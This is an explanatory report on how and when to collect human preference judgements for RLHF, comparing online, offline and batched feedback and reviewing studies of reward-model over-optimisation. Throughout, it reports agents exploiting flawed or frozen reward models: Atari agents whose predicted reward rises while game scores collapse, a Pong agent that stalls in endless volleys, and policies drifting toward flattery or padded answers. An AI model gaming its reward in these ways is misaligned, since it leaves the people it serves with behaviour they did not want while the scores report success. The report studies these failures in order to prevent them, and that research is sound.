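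The resulting agent ate two of the three apples in the arena on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all the falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward, so the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. Only ReQueST agents could do the task.

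The standard agent learned from the true reward rather than human feedback, so the experiment measures the danger of learning by trial and error more than the danger of online judgements. Rahtz and colleagues also list conditions that may not hold elsewhere. People must be able to explore safely and recognise unsafe states. There should be some warning before disaster, but there is none when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor.

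The main objection to collecting judgements in advance is that nobody can foresee every loophole. Leike and colleagues themselves say that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models and that, without further feedback, nobody can correct the loopholes the agents find. They recommend online feedback for distribution shift, off-policy feedback for unacceptable outcomes, and both for reward exploitation.

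ReQueST collects the user's judgements before the agent acts in the world, but it partly resembles online feedback because its questions are not fixed in advance. They depend on the latest reward model, and those with high predicted reward show roughly what a policy trained on that model would try to do.

The safety argument also matters more when the system can take real actions. A bad answer from a chat model in training normally reaches only a labeller, who can mark it down with little harm done. But an assistant that can send emails may send a bad one before a labeller can reject it.

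### Pessimism and the limits of a fixed dataset

The coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data, can also support the case for offline feedback. A fixed dataset may be enough if it covers good policies well, even if it covers bad ones poorly. For this to work, the learner has to avoid responses whose high scores rest on little evidence.

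Pessimistic training scores each response at the low end of its plausible reward. Suppose the reward model gives one response 1.5, plus or minus 0.1, and another 2.0, plus or minus 1. Ordinary training favours the second response, but pessimistic training favours the first because its low end is 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the second.

A short argument shows why coverage of good policies is then enough. Let r be the true reward and r_low a score that never exceeds it. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and J_low(π) for its average low score. If training finds the policy π̂ with the highest J_low, then for any good policy π*

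J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[ r(y) − r_low(y) ]

The right-hand side averages the uncertainty over the good policy's responses, so gaps in the data elsewhere do no harm. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so in practice the rewards here are relative to some reference response. In the earlier example of a model that drifts into flattery, only about 20 comparisons in a thousand compare flattery with anything else. The plausible range for flattery's reward would therefore be wide, and pessimism could keep the policy from drifting towards it without any new judgements.

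In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) keep every reward function that fits the judgements nearly as well as the best one, and train the policy against the least favourable of them. Their practical version trains several reward models and subtracts a multiple of the largest disagreement between any two from the predicted reward. The guarantee requires the set of reward functions to be wide enough to include the true one, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the right width exactly. The subtraction also does not correct errors that all the reward models share, such as overrating flattery in the same way, because the models do not disagree about them.

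The KL penalty offers a different kind of protection. The best policy under it, π*, multiplies each response's starting probability ρ(y|x) by exp(r/β), then divides by the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses. That average cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β), and the multiplier cannot be larger than exp(r_max/β). It follows that

π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

If people judged responses from the starting model, this caps the coverage coefficient of the best policy, whether or not the scores are right. With a reward range of 2, the cap is about 55 at β = 0.5, which is manageable, but about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and at 0.03 the cap is about 9 × 10²⁸. A range of 2 is narrow for their reward model, because they scaled its scores to a standard deviation of one on the starting model's responses,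 so the range covers only one standard deviation either side of the mean.

In the worst case, the number of judgements needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient. If 1,000 comparisons gave enough accuracy on the starting model's responses, guaranteeing the same accuracy for the best policy could require 55,000 at β = 0.5 and about 500 billion at β = 0.1. Real policies may stay far below the cap, since a type of response that starts at 1% can become at most a hundred times more common. But at the penalties Ziegler and colleagues used, the cap is too high to guarantee accuracy with a practical number of judgements.

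The cap also applies only when the starting model generated the judged responses. A developer who reuses another laboratory's dataset loses this protection, so the coverage argument partly conflicts with the reuse argument.

Advocates of online feedback reply that a learner who can gather new data need not depend on the coverage of old data. Weng and colleagues compare the theoretical bounds for the two settings. In the offline bounds, the error is proportional to a coefficient for how well the dataset covers the optimal policy. The online bounds use a "coverability" coefficient instead, which roughly measures how well the best possible single source of data could cover every policy under consideration, so it does not depend on any existing dataset.

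This favours online feedback, with some qualifications. The bounds are for slightly different objectives, because only the online one includes a KL penalty. The online guarantee also requires active exploration, so it does not cover simply asking people about the latest responses. Pessimism steers the policy away from responses whose quality the data leave uncertain, including any excellent ones that the starting model rarely writes.

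### Recorded behaviour as a source of questions

Developers can collect judgements in advance on behaviour that already exists, such as that shown in films. Leike and colleagues estimated that the films over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. Annotating them would cost around $50 million if each hour of film took ten hours of work at $10 an hour.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply the idea to robots and simulated control. Their method, OPRL, starts from recorded behaviour without rewards. It picks pairs of short clips on which several reward models disagree, and a person compares them. The reward model then scores the whole recording, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored data without acting in the environment.

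Before testing OPRL, they checked whether the usual benchmarks need a reward model. They replaced the true rewards in 17 standard tasks with either zeros or the dataset's average reward at every step. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

| Task and source of recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
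| Cheetah, medium skill | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Small maze, varied goals | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze, varied goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

With zero rewards, the algorithm in these tests imitates the recorded behaviour, which works well if that behaviour was good. By Shin and colleagues' measure, meaningless rewards reduced performance by 20% or more in only five of the 17 tasks. A strong score on the other twelve is therefore little evidence that a reward model has learned what people want. Rewards mattered most when the recorded behaviour was random or served many different goals.

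On the small maze, OPRL came close to the result with true rewards after 15 comparisons. The recordings were also useful for tasks that nobody had performed in them. From clips of an agent moving between random points, OPRL learned to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no clip showed a full circuit. In a pole-balancing environment with random recordings, it increased the time the pole stayed upright and in view from 23 to 111 steps out of 200. Programs made many of the judgements, but in a pilot study all six human participants taught OPRL the circling behaviour.

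Asking only about recorded clips can waste judgements on behaviour that no good policy would produce. Pace and colleagues address this with Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from the recordings and uses it to simulate new behaviour. The method finds the best policy for each of several plausible reward functions. It then picks the two policies whose simulated behaviour those reward functions differ on most, and asks a person to compare how they behave. The simulations avoid situations that the recordings cover poorly.

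The experiments counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The online method, PbOP, could act in the real environment. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over six runs.

| Environment | OPRL (recorded clips) | Sim-OPRL (simulated behaviour) | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a toy problem | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
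| Grid world | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Four rooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| Cheetah, random recordings | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Simulated behaviour was consistently more useful to judge than recorded clips, which supports offline collection because nobody has to act in the real environment. But Sim-OPRL needs fewer judgements because it asks about policies that look good under the current reward estimates, and this way of choosing questions borrows much of the reasoning behind online feedback.

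Sim-OPRL also depends heavily on its environment model. If errors in that model alone cause a loss of ε_T points and the developer will accept a total loss of ε, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε_T at 10, lowering the accepted loss from 20 to 12 multiplies the comparisons needed by 25. This analysis gives no guarantee of a loss below 10, however many comparisons people provide.

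Online feedback needed the fewest comparisons in every environment except the toy problem, where it tied with Sim-OPRL. Part of its advantage comes from new observations of how the environment responds rather than from new judgements. In the sepsis task, it needed a third as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL, but it did so by trying unfinished policies on simulated patients. No hospital could allow that with real patients, but a language model can write a new response for a labeller without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

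## The case for collecting judgements in repeated batches

After their trouble with continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues recommended batched collection as "the right middle ground" between online and offline feedback. One round goes as follows:

1. The latest policy writes responses to a set of prompts. In the first round this is simply the starting model.
2. People compare the responses.
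3. Developers retrain the reward model on all the comparisons so far, old and new.
4. The policy trains against this reward model, which stays frozen for the rest of the round.

The policy from step 4 generates the responses for the next round. Human judgements are expensive, so the dataset stays small enough that developers can retrain the reward model from scratch each time.

Most of the advantages come from having more time, which makes quality control and debugging easier. In the continuous system, Scale AI tested its workers by mixing in questions on which trusted labellers already agreed. All these test questions used responses from the starting model, so they looked less and less like the real ones as the policy changed. Between batches, there is time to write new test questions using the current policy's responses.

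Batches also make query selection easier, because researchers in supervised learning already have methods for choosing a whole batch of examples to label. Some methods pick the examples that would change the model's parameters most, and others pick those least like the examples already labelled. Ziegler and colleagues suggest applying these methods to the policy's responses, but they did not try it. In support of batching, they also cite a dialogue study by Li and colleagues (2016), which found in simulation that batched and online training performed about equally well.

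### Spreading the labels over a run

A developer with a budget for a fixed number of labels must decide how many to collect early and how many to leave for later. Two of the early continuous systems used explicit formulas for this, and both collected most of their labels early.

In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a quarter of the comparisons showed a randomly initialised policy. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

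2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had halved after two million frames and fallen to a quarter after six million. The Atari games began with 500 comparisons of random play and used the same formula with five million in place of two million. Suppose a run lasts 50 million frames and uses 5,000 further labels. If the rate follows the formula smoothly, half of those labels arrive in the first 11.6 million frames.

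Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward model that was good from the start but could also adapt when the policy reached new situations. On Atari, they worried that a policy trained on a poor early reward model might learn bad behaviour it could not unlearn.

People followed the schedule only roughly. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues attribute a hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor's departure from the schedule.

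Ziegler and colleagues set a minimum number of labels l(n) that the system must have before the policy trains on its nth response:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/N_π)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N is the total and N_π is the number of responses in the whole run, which was two million. If N is 60,000 and N₀ is, for illustration, 10,000, the schedule looks like this:

| Share of run completed | Labels required | Policy responses per new label |
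|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 20 |
| 25% | 31,875 | 27 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 40 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 80 |
| 90% | 59,500 | 200 |
| 100% | 60,000 | – |

The last tenth of the run adds only 500 labels. The reward model was retrained 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. If these retrainings divide the 50,000 later labels into twenty equal parts, the first would come after about 51,000 responses and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy would then train on its final 447,000 responses with a fixed reward model, so the last part of this online run would effectively be offline.

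Collecting most labels early makes sense if the policy changes most at the beginning. It fits less well with the argument from distribution shift, because labels are then scarcest when the policy is likely to be furthest from where it started. If the policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model late in the run, there will be few new labels to reveal it.

### Batched collection from 2020 to 2024

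Several members of the same OpenAI team put the batched plan into practice a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the comparisons collected so far. They call this "offline", but this report counts it as batched feedback because people judged summaries from new policies as the project went on.

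Each reward model trained on a larger dataset than the last. The published label counts add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the fourth. The sampling of policies followed no systematic plan and often included older models and human-written summaries. As a result, only about 14,700 comparisons in the final dataset, fewer than a quarter, involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

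However, the last batches of these comparisons included summaries from three policies with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from their supervised starting model. The final policy of the same size had a divergence of 18.0 nats. The reward model had therefore been trained on summaries from a policy that had moved about as far as the final one, though not necessarily in the same direction.

Between batches, Stiennon and colleagues checked whether the labellers' standards were changing. Most batches included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. Neither source changed, so any change in how often labellers preferred one to the other would have to come from the labellers. The rate stayed roughly constant. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These results may be largely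 due to the detailed training and regular contact with labellers that the team introduced together with the large batches. The team also improved its settings and data cleaning along the way, so the project shows that batching is workable but not what effect it had on its own.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic collected comparisons in a roughly weekly cycle for about five weeks. They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of very good responses in the data. A policy trained to score highly should supply such responses, so each week they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old, and trained new reward models and policies.

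Bai and colleagues drew their helpfulness data from three sources, with 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from rejection sampling and 22,000 from the weekly policies. Rejection sampling generates several responses, usually 16 in this case, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time on data from the initial model, 70% on data from rejection sampling and 67% on data from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to choose between.

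A controlled test of the weekly data compared two policies trained with the same settings except for the reward model. One reward model was fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other to the same number drawn equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

The test supports collecting fresh judgements, but two differences besides the weekly cycle could have contributed to the result. A third of the mixed dataset came from rejection sampling, which needs no repeated policy training. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project. If so, the later labels would be better regardless of which responses were being judged. The weekly data covered only helpfulness, so the test does not show that the cycle makes a model less harmful.

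*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) extended the cycle beyond text, with two rounds on a single task in which people told an agent to build a tower. The first round used 55,000 recorded interactions with an agent trained by imitation, and the second added feedback on its successor. How best to alternate training with human interaction remained an open question.

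*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger effort, in which Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the chat model. Meta said this was to keep the reward model "on-distribution", meaning accurate for the responses the current policy writes. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Accuracy was still rising as the weekly data accumulated, but each week brought both more data and newer data, so the trend does not show which of the two helped.

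As the Llama 2 chat model improved, labellers rated more pairs as nearly equal, which makes each new label less useful. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Later rounds may therefore need harder prompts or more varied responses to be worth their cost. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which the developers made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

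### What developers disclose now

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's 2026 book, describes how developers buy human comparisons. Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first batches help the vendor and developer agree on what they want, and the developer may throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

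Batched collection often goes wrong because each round has to wait for the one before, and a contract with fixed delivery dates may not allow that. Vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot simply postpone a batch until the policy is ready. An inexperienced team may have to keep paying for judgements of a model it does not trust, and data it cannot use quickly goes stale.

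Developers generally assume that the best comparisons are loosely "on-policy", meaning that the responses come from the current family of models. Lambert considers the need for such data poorly documented, but cites the repeated training stages of Claude and Llama 2 as indirect support.

Some products collect comparisons directly from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two responses and asked which they preferred, and other services offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Because users respond to a recent model, this can work as a continuing source of batches. According to Lambert, companies that run image generators such as Midjourney use people's choices between images to train later models. For other products it varies whether the choices train a model or only help the company to compare versions. (What a model learns from its users' approval is a separate problem.)

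Outsiders cannot see much of this practice. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Developers often explained the form of their comparisons, but said much less about how they chose prompts, filtered the data or selected and trained their labellers. Chalkidis was especially concerned that developers did not disclose in recent documentation how they collected human feedback. His ten survey questions did not cover the number of rounds of judgements or which version of a model wrote the responses.

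Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown. The detailed descriptions from Meta and Anthropic cover models from 2022 to 2024, so they don't establish how often the leading developers now ask people to judge a new policy.

### Choosing the length of a round

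Short rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy, but each round, however short, requires someone to deploy the policy, brief the labellers, check their work and retrain the reward model.

The figures in *Llama 2* suggest that optimisation need not determine how long each round takes. In the final stages, the developers trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run took 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or between 18 and 37 hours in total. The computation fitted within a week, so human work probably accounts for much of the rest of the time.

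Each iteration of such a run split 512 responses into groups of 64 and updated the policy once per group, so the policy could change 1,600 to 3,200 times against one frozen reward model. The developers used a KL penalty and stopped early based on results on held-out prompts, but neither measure adds new human judgements.

A fault can also go unnoticed during a long round. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had followed instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write such text fluently. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had ended. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training. In a batched system, labellers don't see the policy's responses until the round is over, so developers would have to sample them themselves.

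Before retraining the reward model on a new batch, developers can use the batch to measure how well the model predicts people's choices between responses from the policy optimised against it. If accuracy is much lower than on the previous test set, the rounds are probably too long. Some drop is to be expected even from a sound reward model, because better policies produce pairs of responses that are closer in quality.

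### How much weight to give old labels

The designs differ in which comparisons they keep and where each new policy starts:

| System | Schedule | Comparisons used | Start of each new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Continuous | Latest 3,000 | One policy throughout |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | 19 retrainings | All so far | One policy throughout |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Irregular batches | All so far | Supervised model |
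| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly | All so far | New model each round |
| *Llama 2* | Weekly batches, five policy versions | Own data plus public datasets | Base model |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six rounds | All for the reward model, latest batches for DPO | Not specified |

Christiano and colleagues discarded old labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. But they scheduled so many labels early in training that the last 3,000 in a 50-million-frame run would still date back to about frame 8 million.

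Keeping all the old comparisons dilutes each new batch. If all batches are the same size, the newest makes up half of the data after two rounds but only a fourteenth after fourteen. The coverage argument then bounds the coefficient for the policy that wrote the newest batch at 14, compared with 2 when that batch is half of the data. To keep the newest batch at half, each one would have to be as large as all the earlier ones together. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that would take about 8.2 million in total by the fourteenth round. Developers who want recent judgements to count for more would do better to weight them more heavily or drop some old ones.

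Old comparisons may still be useful. Llama 2's developers wanted a reward model for their own chat model's responses, but they kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the training data. They saw no harm from these comparisons and hoped they would help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. Llama 3's recipe sensibly uses older comparisons for the reward model but mainly recent ones for DPO. A reward model has to recognise poor responses as well as good ones, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the stored responses, and those from an early round may be much worse than what the current policy can write.

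Llama 2 also shows that a model can lose skills when it trains only on recent material. Through the third version, each policy learned from the best-scoring responses of the version just before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added top-scoring responses from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures. The problem arose from the responses used to train the policy, but a reward model trained only on recent labels could lose old knowledge in a similar way.

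### Whether to restart the policy

Restarting takes more computation because each new policy has to relearn what the last one learned, but the new policy doesn't inherit behaviors from training against an earlier, worse reward model. For example, if the round-two policy learned to pad its answers because the reward model overrated length, the round-three policy starts without that behavior.

A restart also makes old comparisons more valuable. The new policy begins with the starting model's behaviour and may pass through several earlier styles before reaching new ones, so the reward model must score all of them correctly. Those early judgements matter less if the policy continues from the last round, unless new feedback sends it back towards its earlier behaviour.

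Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer responses, so the pairs in the next batch can become too alike. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several policies at once, from different weeks and different points in training. This also lets developers compare versions directly, but it uses some judgements on older policies.

### How stale a response may be

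Even continuous labelling involves some delay, because requests wait to be labelled. With 1,000 requests waiting at the start of the illustrative schedule above, the policy could train on about 20,000 more responses before the last of those labels was due. By the middle of the run, that figure would be about 40,000. In a weekly cycle, the reward model may be scoring a policy that is a whole training run ahead of the one people judged.

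*Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* tests how much delay training can tolerate elsewhere in the loop, between generating responses and learning from them. To save time, asynchronous RLHF has one copy of the policy generate new responses while another trains on responses from a slightly older version.

Of the training methods tested, an online form of DPO was the most robust to older responses, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. An eight-billion-parameter chat model matched the final performance of ordinary training in half the time. Further savings in computation, however, reduced performance.

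A reward model did the labelling in these experiments, so they do not measure the effect of old human judgements. Old responses and old judgements also cause different problems. An update computed from old responses can push the current policy in a slightly wrong direction. A person's comparison of two old responses remains valid for those responses, but it may provide little information about what the policy writes now.

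## Does a reward model trained once fail as the policy changes?

A reward model has to stay useful for one round with batched feedback and for all of training with offline feedback. Researchers have tested whether it does by freezing a reward model and training a policy against it. Most of the direct tests are from 2017 to 2022 and used Atari games, simulated robots or language models much smaller than current ones. In most of these tests, a program replaced the human judge.

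### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests. In one version of their system, the judge made every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout. The judge was a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. Each robot task used 700 comparisons, and the results are averages of five runs. Each Atari game used 5,500 comparisons (apparently 5,000 in the early-only version), and the results are averages of three runs.

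The reward model trained only on early behaviour performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same long volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy meets different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

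An untrained Pong player loses almost every rally. Suppose people compare 5,000 pairs of clips of its play, and 1,000 of those 10,000 clips show a lost point while only ten show a won point. These comparisons give the reward model plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but hardly any that winning one is good. A policy trained with this reward model would favour safe returns over risky winning shots.

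Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the policy started untrained. When the judge saw only its early behaviour, almost everything the policy later learned was new to the reward model. Language-model developers start from a model that already writes sensible text, so the text judged early on is much closer to what the policy will eventually write.

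Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the frozen reward model under much more favourable conditions. They first trained agents on nine Atari games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, spread over 50 million steps. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. This reward model had learned from judgements of both early and skilful play. A program almost certainly made the judgements here too, because they chose the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels.

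The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In the one run of each of these games that Ibarz and colleagues plotted, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward.

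The reward model probably did not fail because it forgot early labels, since it trained on all the comparisons to date. In most games, its scores also matched the true reward reasonably well on the play of the agent it had trained with. But its training data covered only the loopholes that this agent found, and a new agent can explore differently and find others.

Ibarz and colleagues suggest that imprecisely timed rewards made some of these loopholes possible. The judge compared 25-step clips, so each comparison showed which clip was better overall but not which step deserved the credit. For example, if a reward model gives some credit for approaching a key as well as for taking it, an agent could collect reward by approaching the key repeatedly.

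With online feedback, the judge can mark an exploit as bad once it becomes common in the policy's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only after freezing the feedback. During online training, they saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. The corrections did not need to be immediate. In the runs with human judges, labels arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so the process was closer to batched feedback with about 40 rounds than to continuous judgement.

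### Text judged by people

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human judges to compare online and offline feedback. In their two style tasks, a language model continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. They trained one policy with 5,000 labels on the starting model's responses and another with 5,000 labels collected throughout training. Three labellers then compared the two policies' continuations of each of 1,024 passages, and the majority decided which was better. The researchers used the same procedure for the summarisation tasks, with 60,000 labels.

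| Task | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuation | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 52% | 48% |
| Summary of a Reddit post | 64% | 36% |
| Summary of a news article | 65% | 35% |

The introduction to their paper gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit posts. The lower figure is safer to use because it appears in the full table of human evaluations.

Freezing the reward model clearly did no harm in the style tasks. These tasks were also easy to learn from few judgements, since offline training with 20,000 labels on the starting model's responses did hardly better than with 5,000. Labels on newer responses also brought little improvement.

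The summarisation result favours online feedback, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because results vary between training runs. This variation is a much larger problem than the choice of the 1,024 articles, which adds an error of only one or two points. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. Twice as many labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between two runs can apparently produce a gap almost as large as the one between online and offline feedback.

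ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, are similarly uncertain. On news articles, online training averaged 28.7 and offline training 25.6, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise. Their online policies with 15,000 and 30,000 labels scored 29.6 and 27.0, a difference of 2.6 points between online runs. On Reddit posts, online training scored 11.2 and offline training 11.1.

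The result is still worth taking seriously because labellers preferred the online policy on both datasets, and Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. However, the same pool of labellers provided the training data and the evaluation, and the online policy had more opportunity to learn their habits, including a preference for copied sentences. A later test by Bai and colleagues also supports the result, since crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model had been trained on newer responses.

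### The shape of the decline

These tests compare frozen reward models with updated ones, but they do not show how far a policy can safely train against a frozen one. Measuring that with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then froze each small reward model, optimised a policy against it and tracked the gold score.

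The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. They measure how far the policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where the starting model's average score is zero. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the gain wears off. Best-of-n sampling, another name for rejection sampling with n responses, instead follows

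R(d) = d (α − β d)

with different constants. They proposed the second formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The score returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

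| KL divergence from the starting model (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 1.39 |
| 55 (peak) | 1.48 |
| 100 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.02 |

The true reward stays within 6% of its peak between 25 and 100 nats, so a developer who stops training somewhat early or late loses little. But training to 400 nats erases almost all of the policy's gains.

A better reward model moves the peak outwards. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the reward model's size, while β fell steadily as the model grew. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to about 400 nats and doubles the highest true reward. This supports the offline side, because a larger reward model can postpone the decline without new judgements. More labels on the starting model's responses also helped, once there were more than about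 2,000 comparisons. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data.

The decline need not come from distribution shift. Even on familiar responses, a reward model makes random errors, and optimisation favours responses whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. The expected true gain is then the predicted gain times

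Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of every predicted gain is real. This noise makes the true reward rise less than predicted, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer people judged, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is a plausible reading of the curves, but Gao and colleagues did not test it by giving the reward model new labels.

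They also found that a KL penalty did not increase the true reward the policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later papers support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also reports that optimizing against a fixed reward model brings real improvement at first, often followed by a decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to DPO and similar methods, so training on stored comparisons can overoptimize a policy even when no reward model scores new responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted that paper's win rates well,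 but so did a quadratic in d.

These experiments depend on a simulated judge, which limits what they can establish. The gold model and the small models share an architecture, so they may make similar mistakes, which would hide some failures that people would notice. The gold score also cannot show when human judges approve of something they should not.

### Over-optimisation across rounds

If the decline comes from moving too far from the judged responses, new judgements along the way should postpone it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, and that α and β stay the same. Each step then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

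d (α − β log d + β log k)

Spreading feedback over k rounds therefore adds β d log k to the final reward. In the illustration above, a policy that covers a distance of 10 against one frozen reward model ends with a true reward of 1.39. Two rounds raise this to 2.78, three to 3.59 and four to 4.17, so each new round adds less than the one before. The formula can't hold for many rounds, because the reward it predicts grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues had not tested the prediction and left that to future work.

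Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran experiments of this kind on a language model with 410 million parameters, which they trained over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with seven billion parameters compared pairs of answers in place of people. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on these comparisons, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very small, so the policy could change a lot. Most of the results are averages over eight runs.

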